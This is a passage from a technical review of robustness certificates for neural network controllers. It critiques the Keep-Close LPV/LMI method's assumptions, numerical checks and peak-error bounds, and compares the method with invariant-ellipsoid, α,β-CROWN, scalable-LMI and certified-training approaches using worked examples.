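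Both the journal version and the preprint, *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, assume that the parameter s is continuously differentiable and that its rates lie in a known box. The mean-value point c does not generally have this property, even for a single tanh neuron. Suppose x̂ stays at −1 while x rises smoothly from −0.5 to 4. At first, c is negative because it lies between two negative states. At the end, the average slope of tanh between the states is 0.35. Tanh has this slope only at ±1.11, and −1.11 lies outside the segment from −1 to 4, so c must end at 1.11. It can't pass through zero on the way, because the slope there is 1 and the average slope over a segment is always smaller. So c has to jump, and a storage function that depends on c could jump too.

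The averaged Jacobian avoids this problem because, for a smooth network, it is a smooth function of d, x and x̂, so its derivative exists whenever these signals are differentiable. A storage function should therefore depend on the averaged gain Λ and not on c. A step change in the command can still make Λ jump if the command passes through an activation function. In the running example the command bypasses the activation, so a step changes the rate of change of Λ but not Λ itself.

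The rate limits remain harder to justify than the limits on Λ, because they depend on the motion the analyst is trying to bound. In the running example, suppose |r| ≤ 0.68 and both states stay within 1 of zero. Then |dx/dt| is at most 4.09 and |dx̂/dt| at most 5.04. The averaged slope changes by at most 1.54 per unit of either state, so |dΛ/dt| is at most 14.1. These numbers assume that x stays in the region and that the height of the command is limited. A finite L2 norm does not limit the height, since a short pulse can be arbitrarily high and still have a small norm. A certificate with rate limits therefore covers fewer commands than the theorem's "every η of finite norm".

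Zenati and Aouf do not say whether P was constant in their case studies, what rate limits they assumed if it was not, or how they reduced the inequality to a finite number of conditions. A constant P would be safer because it makes the differentiability assumption unnecessary.

### Checking what the solver returns

LMI solvers use floating-point arithmetic and stop when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance. At the smallest γ, which is the limit of what can be proved, the matrix is no longer strictly negative definite, so rounding can make the returned solution violate the constraints. In the running example with |x| ≤ 1, the optimal weight is λ = 1.0996. Rounding it to 1.10 makes λκ² equal to 1.0003, which violates the condition λκ² < 1.

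The remedy is to accept a slightly larger γ and use the slack for the check. Take a = 0.679 and κ = 0.954, rounded in the safe directions, and let

p = 0.75,  λ = 1.09,  γ² = 2.

The check uses only finite decimals. The product λκ² is 0.992, which is below 1. At the corner with the slowest decay, the remaining part of the matrix has rows (−0.5185, 0.75) and (0.75, −1.09). It is negative definite because its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant, 0.565165 − 0.5625 = 0.002665, is positive. At Λ = −4, the first entry becomes −4 and the determinant 3.7975, so the condition holds there too. This proves γ = 1.415 without a solver, and this value is less than 1 per cent above the optimum.

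For larger problems, the analyst can round P and the weights to fractions and test each matrix in exact arithmetic. The test factorises the negated matrix as in Gaussian elimination and succeeds if all pivots are positive. Interval arithmetic is faster. It replaces each number with bounds that are certain to contain it, so positive lower bounds on all the pivots prove that the original matrix is negative definite. If the test is inconclusive, the analyst can increase γ slightly and solve again. The analyst must also check that P is positive semidefinite.

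The limits on Λ and κ need the same care, because an exact check of the LMI does not certify the gain if κ was rounded down. Scaling also matters, because the entries of P can differ by many orders of magnitude when one state is thousands of metres and another is a few metres per second. A solver tolerance that is negligible for the large entries may be as large as the small ones. Numerical problems can also make a solver report that no solution exists when there is one.

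### What IQClab does

Zenati and Aouf computed their bounds with IQClab, a MATLAB toolbox that Veenman, Scherer and co-authors introduced in 2021. It extends MATLAB's Robust Control Toolbox with IQC methods for uncertain and LPV systems and works with several LMI solvers.

The user supplies a linear model and a description of each uncertain block, such as a static curve with given sector limits. The toolbox expresses these descriptions as IQCs, assembles the matrix inequality and passes it to a solver, which returns the smallest γ it can find. This spares the user the long, error-prone algebra of writing out the extended system by hand. In the arm study, Zenati and Aouf supplied the reference model, the deviation system, and the limits on the gravity term and on the remainder of the training error.

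The toolbox does not check whether the supplied limits describe the network. If the range of Λ is too narrow, the solver returns an invalid γ that looks no different from a valid one. Zenati and Aouf report γ = 0.04009 for the arm but do not print P, the weights, or the range of Λ they gave the toolbox. With P and the weights, a reader could repeat the final check without IQClab. The missing range matters even more, because no storage function can cover the full range of their printed gain formula, so the analysis behind the 0.04009 must have used a narrower range or different equations.

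## Peak error, and the region in which the certificate holds

In the running example, the bound γ = 0.141 assumes that both states stay within 0.5 of zero. Proving this requires a limit on the deviation at every moment, which an L2 bound does not provide. For example, a pulse of height 1 that lasts 0.01 seconds has an L2 norm of only 0.1.

Zenati and Aouf nevertheless use γ to limit the deviation at each moment. They state that the L2 norm of the deviation is at least as large as its peak, and for the robot arm they conclude that

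|θ(t) − θ_r(t)| ≤ 0.04009 (‖r‖₂² + ‖θ_r‖₂²)^½

at every time t, where θ_r is the reference angle and r the command. They draw their envelopes around the reference trajectory from this inequality.

The mistake is visible from the units. A peak angle is in radians, but the L2 norm of an angle is in radians times the square root of a unit of time. Which is larger therefore depends on the unit of time, and a general law cannot depend on that. For example, if time is measured in milliseconds instead of seconds, the pulse above is 10 units wide and its norm is 3.2, which is larger than its peak.

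The size of the error depends on how fast the deviation system responds. For dζ/dt = −aζ + κx̂, with time in seconds, the L2 gain is κ/a, but the correct factor for the peak (derived below) is κ/√(2a), which is √(a/2) times the gain. An envelope drawn from γ is therefore about 4 per cent too narrow at the running example's decay rate of a = 2.146, and too narrow by a factor of five at a = 50. Below a = 2 the envelope happens to be valid, although the argument for it is still wrong.

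### Bounding the peak through the derivative

One repair keeps γ and adds a bound on how fast the deviation changes. For a scalar z with z(0) = 0, the derivative of z² is 2z(dz/dt), so integrating and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

z(t)² = 2 ∫₀ᵗ z (dz/dt) dτ ≤ 2 ‖z‖₂ ‖dz/dt‖₂.

The units of time now cancel. The inequality also implies that the L2 norm is at least as large as the peak if ‖dz/dt‖₂ is at most half of ‖z‖₂, that is, if the deviation changes slowly.

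If both norms are finite, z must eventually return to zero, so the factor 2 is unnecessary. The analyst can also integrate backwards from infinity to t, and adding the two results gives z(t)² ≤ ‖z‖₂‖dz/dt‖₂. For a triangular pulse of height 1 and width 0.01, the resulting bound on the peak is 1.07.

In the running example, 1 + Λ lies between −3 and −2.146, so the norm of dζ/dt is at most 3 × 0.141 + 0.303 = 0.727 times that of x̂. The first version of the inequality then bounds the peak of ζ by 0.453‖x̂‖₂, and the second by 0.321‖x̂‖₂. Both bounds are valid but loose, since the best possible factor is 0.146.

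This repair is more useful for the lander, because its velocity deviation is the derivative of its position deviation and Zenati and Aouf report gains for both. Along the first horizontal axis, the gains are 0.0988 for position and 0.0119 for velocity, so the peak position deviation is at most √(2 × 0.0988 × 0.0119) = 0.049 times the norm of the reference signals. That is about half the width of an envelope drawn from 0.0988. The same is true of the other two axes, so the position envelopes are valid if the reported gains are. This argument does not cover the velocity envelopes, which would need a bound on the deviation in acceleration. Applying the repair to the arm would require an L2 gain for the angular velocity, which is missing.

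### The peak theorem

The second repair is in Zenati and Aouf's own paper, where the second theorem bounds the peak directly and yields the number σ. Its proof uses the stored energy V(T), which the proof of the L2 bound drops.

Start from the dissipation inequality without the output term:

dV/dt ≤ |η|² − λ rᵀMr.

The corresponding matrix inequality is Q(P) + λN₁ᵀMN₁ ≺ 0, which is the earlier one without its γ term. Integrate from 0 to T with χ(0) = 0. A hard IQC keeps the integral of rᵀMr non-negative, so

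V(T) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ |η|² dt.

The energy stored at time T is therefore at most what the reference signals have supplied by then. It remains to relate V to the output. Suppose z = Cχ, where C is now the output matrix of the extended system, and require that the matrix with block rows

(P, Cᵀ),

(C, σ²I)

is positive definite. By the Schur complement, this is equivalent to σ² > 0 and P ≻ CᵀC/σ². It follows that

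|z(T)|² = χᵀCᵀCχ ≤ σ²V(T) ≤ σ² ∫₀ᵀ |η|² dt.

This holds for every T, so the peak of z is at most σ‖η‖₂. Both matrix inequalities are linear in P, λ and σ², so a solver can minimise σ² just as it minimised γ². The bound at time T is stronger than the theorem's final statement, because the integral on its right-hand side ends at T. An envelope drawn from σ can therefore start with zero width and widen only as the reference signals act, unlike the envelope above, which has its full width from the start.

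In the running example, V = pζ² and the first condition reduces to λκ² < 1 and p < 2aλ. The largest p is therefore just below 2a/κ². The second condition is σ² > 1/p, which gives

σ = κ/√(2a) = 0.303/√(2 × 2.146) = 0.146.

The same limits on Λ and ε cannot give a smaller σ. If Λ is fixed at −1 − a and ε = κx̂, then a reference state that grows like e^(at) until time T produces a deviation at T of exactly κ/√(2a) times its norm.

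A P from the L2 theorem also works here, because that theorem's matrix inequality is stricter than the one needed, but the resulting σ is usually larger than necessary. In the running example, the best p for the L2 gain is a/κ², which is half the best p for the peak and gives σ = 0.207.

The proof assumes that z depends only on the stored state χ. In Zenati and Aouf's general model, z also contains direct terms in η and in the uncertain signals q. Their proof drops these terms without comment, but the theorem is false when they are included. For example, let z = ζ + 0.1d. A command pulse of height h lasting 1/h² seconds has an L2 norm of 1 but makes z jump by 0.1h. Since h can be arbitrarily large, no finite σ exists. The theorem therefore requires that no input feed directly into z. Both case studies meet this condition because their outputs are positions, angles and velocities, which are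 all states.

Zenati and Aouf do not report a value of σ for either case study, although computing one would have given them valid envelopes. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, σ is relative to both outputs, so it is useful only if that version's γ is below 1.

### Commands that never die out

A step command, which jumps to a new value and stays there, has an infinite L2 norm. The periodic command in one of Zenati and Aouf's arm simulations also has an infinite L2 norm if it continues forever. Their theorems do not cover such commands, but the dissipation inequality still holds over any finite time horizon.

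Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, build this finite-horizon reading into their definitions. They train controllers subject to a dissipation inequality that must hold for every T, and they allow any signal whose square has a finite integral over each finite interval, which includes a step. The same reading works for Keep-Close because the uncertain blocks are causal, so their outputs up to time T do not depend on later inputs. The analyst can therefore set the signals to zero after T without changing anything before T.

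The bounds then grow with the horizon. If the command in the running example steps from 0 to 0.4, the L2 norm of x̂ is about 4 after 100 time units. The L2 norm of the deviation is then bounded by 0.57, and its peak is bounded through σ by 0.59. The actual deviation settles at 0.034.

Dividing the L2 bound by √T shows that the root-mean-square deviation is at most 0.141 times the root-mean-square reference state over every horizon T. This limits the average error under a permanent command, but not the peak error.

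To limit the peak as well, the analyst can include a decay rate β > 0 in the dissipation inequality:

dV/dt ≤ −2βV + |η|² − λ rᵀMr.

Old inputs now count for less. If the constraints hold at every moment, as sector constraints do, multiplying by e^(2βt) and integrating gives

V(T) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−2β(T−t)) |η(t)|² dt ≤ (largest |η|²)/(2β).

The right-hand side no longer grows with T. For a fixed β the condition is still an LMI, so the analyst can try several values of β and keep the best. Constraints with filters need more care, because an integral that is non-negative at every T can become negative when its integrand is multiplied by the weight e^(2βt).

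For the running example, a direct argument gives the same result. Suppose |x̂| never exceeds X. Then |ζ| shrinks whenever a|ζ| is larger than κX, so a deviation that starts at zero stays below

(κ/a)X = 0.141X.

This factor equals γ only because the deviation has a single state that does not oscillate. In larger systems the ratio of peak output to peak input can exceed the L2 gain.

### Manoeuvres that end

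A landing ends at touchdown, and the deviation at that moment matters most. An analysis over a fixed horizon can use a time-dependent storage function V = χᵀP(t)χ. The first matrix inequality then contains dP/dt in place of ∂P and has to hold only from 0 to the final time T. To bound only the error at touchdown, the second inequality, P ≻ CᵀC/σ², has to hold only at T.

A bound over a finite time can exist even if the system is unstable. For dx/dt = 0.1x + w with x starting at zero, no bound holds over infinite time, but after 10 seconds |x| is at most 5.65‖w‖₂. If the limits on Λ change during the manoeuvre, the analyst can also use each set of limits only while it applies.

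A finite-horizon analysis would suit the lander. The Apollo guidance law is worked out backwards from the landing, and its acceleration command contains the term 12(r_t − r)/t_go², where r is the current position, r_t the target and t_go the time left. The gain on a position error is 0.0033 per second squared with a minute left and 12 per second squared with one second left, so a network that imitates this law closely must become very steep near the target. An infinite-horizon analysis has to allow for that steepness throughout the descent, but a finite-horizon analysis can confine it to the end. Zenati and Aouf used the infinite-horizon theorem. The norms are finite because the lander receives no command and its reference state decays to zero, but the resulting γ does not isolate the touchdown error.

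### The circular argument, and how to break it

The peak bounds above are still circular. They rely on limits on Λ that hold only while x and x̂ stay in a region. The analyst can check that x̂ stays there by simulating the reference loop, but the real state is x = x̂ + ζ, and only the bound on ζ guarantees that x stays there too.

The arm's gravity term has the same problem, because its sector limit of 0.364 holds only for angles within ±π/2. Zenati and Aouf state sector limits for the lander's drag at all velocities, but these can hold only over a bounded range of velocities, because drag grows with the square of speed and its ratio to velocity exceeds any fixed limit at high enough speeds.

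A first-exit argument removes the circularity. Suppose that |x̂| stays below 0.38 and that the peak bound, if it applies, keeps |ζ| below 0.05. Now suppose that x leaves the region |x| < 0.5, and let t₁ be the first time at which |x| = 0.5. Both states stay in the region until t₁, so every limit holds and the bound on ζ is valid up to t₁. Hence |x(t₁)| is less than 0.38 + 0.05 = 0.43, which contradicts |x(t₁)| = 0.5. So x never leaves the region.

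For a command of 0.4 that lasts one time unit and then returns to zero, the reference state peaks at 0.380 and has an L2 norm of 0.331, so σ limits the deviation to 0.146 × 0.331, or just under 0.049.

The argument has several requirements:

- The state must start inside the region and move continuously, so that it cannot jump across the boundary.
- The bound must leave some room. If it only showed |x(t₁)| ≤ 0.5, there would be no contradiction.
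- The bound must hold at time t₁ using only what happened before t₁, because the limits may fail afterwards. A hard IQC satisfies this requirement, while a soft one needs the correction for the energy still held in its filter.
- It must be a bound on the peak, not on the L2 norm.

Zenati and Aouf's theorems assume that the varying parameter stays in its admissible set. Neither case study proves this, although the simulated trajectories stay inside the envelopes. For the arm, a proof would need a σ for which max |θ_r| + σ‖η‖₂ < π/2, and a corresponding check for the limits on Λ.

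### Invariant ellipsoids

Before Keep-Close appeared, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) had solved this problem for stability analysis in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. They compute an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop is certain to return to its equilibrium. Their plant runs in discrete time and receives no command.

The analysis starts with a chosen limit v̄ on how far the inputs of the first-layer neurons may move from their equilibrium values. Interval arithmetic then gives limits on the inputs of all later neurons. Within these limits, each activation satisfies a local sector inequality that is tighter than the global one. For tanh with the equilibrium at zero and v̄ = 0.5, the lower slope bound of the sector is 0.92 instead of 0.

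Two matrix inequalities complete the proof. The first makes V = xᵀPx decrease from one step to the next, provided that the local sectors hold. The second is

WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ v̄ᵢ²

for each first-layer neuron i, where Wᵢ is its row of weights. It guarantees that the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 lies inside the region where the sectors hold. If the state is in the ellipsoid at one step, the sectors hold, so V decreases and the state is still in the ellipsoid at the next step. By induction it never leaves. This is the discrete-time counterpart of the first-exit argument.

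A second theorem by Yin and colleagues allows for uncertainty in the plant, described by hard IQCs. The ellipsoid then lies in the combined space of plant and filter states. Since the filter starts at zero, the certified starting states form the slice of the ellipsoid where the filter state is zero.

Yin and colleagues test the method on an inverted pendulum with a torque limit of 0.7 newton metres. The controller is a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. They trained it by reinforcement learning with all biases fixed at zero, so that the upright position is an equilibrium. They assume that the angle stays within ±0.73 radians and that the first-layer inputs stay within ±0.1. On that range of angles, θ − sin θ lies in a sector from 0 to 0.087 and has a slope of at most 0.2548. After solving the LMIs, they check that both assumptions hold on the ellipsoid, a step missing from the Keep-Close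 studies.

*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) gets a similar result from much simpler tests. The network must lie between two linear gains. The closed-loop matrix must have non-negative off-diagonal entries with the lower gain and be stable with the upper gain. A quadratic storage function then exists, and its level sets provide invariant regions around the origin. The sign condition is restrictive, and the arm cannot meet it together with the stability condition. In the arm's equations, the angle acts on the angular acceleration with a coefficient of −10 + Λ, which is negative for every gain below 10, and the loop is not stable with a constant gain of 10 or more.

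Zenati and Aouf present Keep-Close as more general than region-of-attraction methods because it covers tracking and transient behaviour. But it still needs the invariance proof that those methods contain, and its own peak theorem can supply one. The inequality that confines the ellipsoid has the same form as the second LMI of the peak theorem, with Wᵢ in place of C. Let mᵢ be the largest magnitude of neuron i's input along the reference trajectory, and let E be the norm of the reference signals. If

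E² WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ < (v̄ᵢ − mᵢ)²

for every first-layer neuron, with zeros added to Wᵢ for any filter states, the deviation can never push a neuron's input past its limit v̄ᵢ. The analyst has to add one small LMI per first-layer neuron, which means 13 for the arm and 40 for the lander.

### The certified command range of the running example

The running example can now have a complete certificate. Let |r| ≤ X at all times, and let both loops start from the same state, with magnitude at most X. The reference loop dx̂/dt = −3x̂ + 3r then keeps |x̂| ≤ X, because x̂ always moves towards r. As long as the limits for the region |x| ≤ 0.5 hold, the deviation stays below 0.141X, so

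|x| < 1.141X.

This is at most 0.5 if X ≤ 0.438, and the first-exit argument then shows that x never leaves the region. The certificate therefore covers every command with |r| ≤ 0.438, including steps and periodic signals. For these commands, it guarantees that the real state stays within 0.062 of the reference. If r is held at 0.438, the real loop settles at 0.484, a deviation of 0.046.

The conclusion also holds when the initial states differ slightly. A deviation that starts at or below 0.141X in magnitude never exceeds that value, so for X = 0.438 the initial states can differ by up to 0.061.

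The choice of 0.5 for the region was arbitrary, and other choices certify different ranges:

| Both states within | Deviation at most | Certified commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.030 X | \|r\| ≤ 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 X | \|r\| ≤ 0.438 |
| 0.75 | 0.442 X | \|r\| ≤ 0.520 |
| 1 | 1.41 X | \|r\| ≤ 0.416 |
| 1.2 | 5.55 X | \|r\| ≤ 0.183 |

A small region leaves little room for the reference to move, while in a large region the limits are so weak that the deviation bound takes up the room. Yin and colleagues describe the same trade-off in choosing v̄ and suggest trying a grid of values and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

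The analyst can improve this result by bounding x and x̂ separately. The training error depends only on x̂, so κ needs to cover only |x̂| ≤ X. With |x| limited to 0.93, the certificate then holds for commands up to 0.61.

The true limit is 0.716, above which the loop has no stable equilibrium. For any command below it, dx/dt points inwards at x = ±1.317, so a state that starts between those points cannot pass them.

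Better analysis cannot make this certificate global, because the tanh term saturates and the plant is unstable. If the command is 2 for one time unit and then returns to zero, the reference state rises and then decays, so both reference signals have finite norms. But before the command ends, the real state passes 3.997, beyond which the feedback cannot bring it back. The deviation then grows forever, and the ratio of its norm to those of the reference signals is infinite. A theorem that guarantees a finite γ for every η of finite norm therefore cannot apply to this loop. Nor can it apply to any other unstable linear plant if the command can push the state to where the network's bounded feedback is too weak to return it. For such a plant, the certificate must state the permitted commands and starting states along with γ and σ.

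## How tight the bounds are, and what other methods achieve

In the running example, the certificate guarantees that the deviation is at most 0.141 times the reference state for commands of up to 0.438. The true worst case is 0.105 times, so the certified bound is 34 per cent too high. This comparison is rarely possible for larger loops, because their true worst case is usually unknown.

### Where the running example loses accuracy

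This loop is simple enough to find the worst command by hand. As long as |r| ≤ 0.438, the reference state stays within 0.438 of zero. The real state stays within 0.484, where the real loop settles if the command stays at its limit. The deviation is large when the training error is large relative to x̂ and when it decays slowly. Both effects get worse as the states move away from zero, so the worst command stays at 0.438 for a long time. The training error is then 0.238 times x̂ and the deviation decays at a rate of 2.258, which gives a ratio of 0.105. No other command in the range gives a larger ratio, either in L2 norm or at the peak.

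The certificate instead used κ = 0.303 and a = 2.146, which are the limits for states within 0.5 of zero. Adding the missing information one item at a time shows what each omission costs:

| Information added | Bound relative to x̂ | Bound relative to d and x̂ together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| x̂ stays within 0.438 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| The gain between the states the loops actually reach | 0.105 | 0.105 |
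| The reference loop produces x̂ from d | 0.105 | 0.074 |

The last row matters because Keep-Close's matrix inequality treats d and x̂ as independent, so its bound must also hold for a reference state that moves without any command. In this reference loop, ‖x̂‖₂ never exceeds ‖d‖₂ if the loop starts at rest, so the combined norm is at least √2 times ‖x̂‖₂. By Keep-Close's own measure, the certificate is loose by a factor of 1.9, and the largest single cause is that the inequality omits the relation between d and x̂. Adding the reference loop's equations to the extended system includes this relation but makes the matrix inequality somewhat larger.

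The bounds get looser as the range of commands grows. For commands of up to 0.61, the method that bounds x and x̂ separately certifies a ratio of 0.50 relative to x̂, but the true worst case is 0.28. Most of this gap comes from the limit on Λ, which uses the slope of tanh at x = 0.93. But Λ is an average slope between x̂ and x, and x̂ never exceeds 0.61. Using the smallest average slope for such pairs lowers the bound to 0.32. This tighter bound confines x to a smaller region, and repeating the calculation there gives 0.29.

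### Gains that the network never produces

The running example has one state and one gain, so it avoids several kinds of conservatism that appear in larger loops.

An LPV model lets the gain vary freely within its limits, although in the real loop the state determines the gain. Consider a lightly damped joint whose deviation obeys

d²e/dt² + 0.2 de/dt + k e = 0,

where the reference is at rest and the network makes the stiffness k vary with the angle between 1 and 4. The real joint always comes to rest, because its energy (kinetic energy plus the energy stored in the nonlinear spring) falls whenever it moves. In the LPV model, k could be 4 whenever the joint moves towards zero and 1 whenever it moves away. Each swing would then be 1.59 times as large as the one before. The LPV model is therefore unstable, and no storage function of any kind can certify it.

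For the robot arm's deviation equation, by contrast, the LPV model is stable, and the loss comes entirely from requiring a quadratic storage function with a constant P. No constant P covers gains from 0 to more than about 8.65, yet without uncertainty and training error, the equation is stable however Λ varies between 0 and any fixed limit below 10. The most harmful variation again makes the arm stiff on the way in and soft on the way out, but the damping is strong enough that each swing reaches at most 0.84 times the previous one.

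Limiting each entry of Λ separately adds more gain combinations that never occur. Suppose a single neuron drives two actuators, with gains 3θ and −5θ, and its slope θ stays between 0.6 and 1. The total gain is −2θ, which lies between −2 and −1.2. This stabilises the plant dx/dt = x + u₁ + u₂, which is stable when the total gain is below −1. Separate limits also allow the first gain to be 3 while the second is −3, and at that corner of the box the total is zero and the plant is unstable.

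Sector bounds are less accurate when they cover a wider range of a curve than the closed loop reaches. The arm's gravity term has a sector limit of 0.364 for angles up to 90 degrees. If the analyst could show that the arm stays within 30 degrees, a limit of 0.046, about an eighth as large, would be enough.

### One Lipschitz constant or a limit for every entry

A box around Λ is crude but much better than a single bound on the size of Λ. Jin and Lavaei measured the difference on a simulated formation of four aircraft with 15 states in total. Each aircraft has its own neural controller, which receives only the distances to its neighbours. The first controller, for example, depends on only one of the 15 states.

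With a single bound on the whole network, the matrix inequality certified stability for controllers with a Lipschitz constant of up to 0.8. This bound allows every controller to react to every state, which the real controllers cannot do. Setting the bound to zero wherever a controller cannot react to a state raised the limit to 1.2.

Using the signs of the partial derivatives raised it further, to as much as 2.5. If a partial derivative had been positive throughout recent training steps, Jin and Lavaei kept its upper limit and set its lower limit slightly below zero. Signs observed during training are only samples, so the 2.5 is certified for a particular network only if a separate calculation confirms the signs.

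In one simulated manoeuvre, a certified five-layer network outperformed the linear controller, with a cost of 41.0 against 58.3. The certificate is local, though, because it relies on a slope between −1 and 0 for the nonlinearity sin θ − θ, which Jin and Lavaei state for angles within 90 degrees.

Jin and Lavaei also prove that, for a linear plant, all the conservatism in their test comes from enlarging the set of controllers it covers. In the larger set, each entry of the gain is a separate operator that stays within its limits but may have memory, so its output can depend on past inputs. Their matrix inequality has a solution exactly when the loop is stable for every controller in this set.

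This also explains the result for the arm. A constant P that covered every gain from 0 to 9 would also cover operators with memory that stay within the same limits, and some of those destabilise the arm. The network has no memory, but this type of test cannot take that into account.

### The same controller under two methods

Another approach analyses the nonlinear equations directly, without replacing the network with a varying gain or quadratic constraints. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, from April 2026, compares this approach with an LMI on the same controller and storage function.

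The plant is an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a torque limit of 0.75 newton metres, just enough to hold it horizontal. A disturbance adds up to a tenth of that torque. The controller has two internal states and eight ReLU neurons. The goal was to find the largest region of states that the loop never leaves and in which the gain from the disturbance to the pendulum's state is at most 100. That gain limit is loose, so the experiment tests the size of the certified region more than the tightness of γ.

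The LMI describes the sine, the torque limit and the neurons by sector inequalities. The alternative is α,β-CROWN, a program for verifying neural networks. It takes a box of states and disturbances and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which the required inequality holds. If the bound is positive, the inequality holds throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again, which is called branch and bound. The researchers measured each certified region by its area in the plane of angle (in radians) and angular velocity (in radians per second):

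| Method | Area, gain bound | Time | Area, uncertain actuator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| α,β-CROWN, same storage function | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained storage function | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained controller and storage function | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

In the gain problem, α,β-CROWN certified a region 51 times as large as the LMI did, but took about 300 times as long. A gradient-descent search found counterexamples as soon as the area exceeded about 8.2, which is close to the area α,β-CROWN certified. Almost all of the gap between the LMI's 0.16 and 8.2 is therefore due to the conservatism of the quadratic constraints.

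The factor of 51 applies to this quadratic storage function, which came from a controller design that ignored the torque limit. In the comparison, the size of the region and the weights of the constraints were variables in the LMI, but P was fixed. An LMI with P as a variable too might certify more than 0.16.

The uncertain-actuator problem has no disturbance, but the actuator adds an unknown torque of up to 25 per cent of the commanded torque. α,β-CROWN's advantage falls to a factor of 7.6, partly because the LMI certifies a region five times as large as before.

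Direct verification has drawbacks besides the time it takes. Its branch-and-bound search becomes harder with each added state, and the lander's deviation system has six states, plus six reference states as inputs, whereas the pendulum loop has only four. The program also proves only strict inequalities. Both sides of the inequality approach zero near the equilibrium, so the researchers excluded a neighbourhood with a radius of about 0.03. A complete proof needs a separate argument for that region.

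They also found the box enclosing each candidate region by sampling and adding a small margin, so the proof has a gap if a box misses part of its region. For a quadratic storage function, the exact box follows from P⁻¹, but for a neural storage function, the box needs its own verified bound. Both methods analyse a pendulum model with 0.01-second time steps, so neither result automatically covers the continuous motion between steps.

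### Larger networks

An LMI that treats each neuron separately grows with the size of the network. Describing the whole network by a single Lipschitz constant keeps the LMI small but discards most of the information about how the plant and network interact. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, from September 2026, develops a compromise between the two.

The method splits the full matrix inequality into one condition on the plant and one on the network, linked by three auxiliary matrices. It works through the network layer by layer, passing a single matrix summary from each layer to the next. The final LMI contains only the plant and the last two layers, however deep the network is. If this LMI has no solution, the algorithm adjusts the auxiliary matrices and repeats the process, up to ten times. A failure after ten rounds is inconclusive, because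 the full inequality may still have a solution.

The researchers tested the method on two artificial loops with 50 neurons per layer, and on a simplified spacecraft docking problem. They certified the incremental gain, which compares two trajectories of the same loop. The table gives the smallest bound that each approach reached:

| Loop | Full LMI | Reduced LMI | Single Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
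| One-state plant, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One-state plant, 100 layers | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five-state plant, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the full LMI worked for 60 layers (3,000 neurons) but not for 80. At 5,000 layers, the algorithms that give the tightest bounds also failed. One ran out of memory and another needed more than an hour, so the researchers used faster formulas that give looser bounds. Their reported run times cover one test at the final γ, not the search for it.

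The docking result is the most relevant to practical control. The network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and adds a correction to a linear controller. Each thruster's strength may differ from its nominal value by up to 5 per cent. The reduced LMI gives a bound 7 per cent higher than the full LMI's, and the single Lipschitz constant gives a bound 56 per cent higher than the full LMI's. There is no lower bound from simulation, so it is not known how far the bound of 1.15 is from the true gain.

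The lander's network has only 120 hidden neurons, so its size would not prevent a neuron-by-neuron LMI, but the slope limits might. These results use the global slope range from 0 to 1 for every activation. That range includes the case in which no neuron responds, so the rest of the loop must be stable without the network. The docking example meets this condition because the linear controller stabilises the spacecraft on its own. The running example does not, because its plant is unstable and the network provides all the stabilising feedback. Analysing it this way would require local slope limits and a proof that the state stays in the region where they hold.

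### Training a controller that the LMI can certify

A loose certificate is less of a problem if the designer can choose the network to suit it. Junnarkar and colleagues train controllers by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to increase a reward. After every step they check an LMI and, if it has no solution, move the network's parameters to nearby values for which it does. The final controller therefore comes with a certificate, which Keep-Close cannot guarantee because it takes the network as given.

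The first test is an inverted pendulum with a reward for using little torque. The unconstrained networks learned to apply no torque, which maximised the reward but let the pendulum fall. The certified network, with 16 neurons, had to stabilise the pendulum, and did so at about a tenth of the cost of a linear controller trained under the same LMI, although it took longer to bring the pendulum upright.

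The second test is a cart carrying a flexible metal rod. The LMI models the rod as rigid and adds an unknown dynamic block with a gain of at most 0.1. Junnarkar and colleagues chose this limit so that the set of possible plants includes the flexible rod. The certificate guarantees that the gain from a disturbance force to the state of the rigid model is below 1. The certified network earned almost as much reward as an unconstrained network of the same type, and much more than the linear controller.

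They also tried adding a penalty for violating the LMI instead of correcting the network after each step. This worked on the pendulum. On the rod, when the penalty was strong enough to produce a certifiable controller, that controller earned only about a quarter of the reward.

The main limit of this approach is the size of the network and plant. With 32 neurons instead of 16, training on the pendulum became unstable and the average cost rose from 0.05 to 0.27 of the maximum. The number of operations for one correction grows with the sixth power of the number of plant states plus neurons. For a network and plant of the lander's size, that sum is seven times as large as for the pendulum, so each correction would need more than 100,000 times as many operations. Checking a fixed network takes much less computation and would need about 3,000 times as many operations as for the pendulum.

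### When the LPV and LMI route is worth its looseness

Matrix inequalities suit the rod example because the unknown block can contain vibrations, delays and other unmodeled dynamics, as long as they respect the gain limit. α,β-CROWN needs a finite list of variables with known ranges. It can handle the uncertain actuator because the unknown torque at each moment is a number between known limits. An unknown dynamic block doesn't provide such a list, because its output also depends on the past and the analyst does not know how many states it has. The adversarial-training work describes the actuator by a quadratic constraint and leaves constraints with memory to future work.

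The LMI covers an unlimited time horizon in one calculation, whereas the mixed-integer reachability analysis by Sosnin and Tsay covered four time steps. It also returns γ directly, and engineers can use γ when they analyse a larger system that contains the loop. It is fast enough for a designer to test many versions of a controller.

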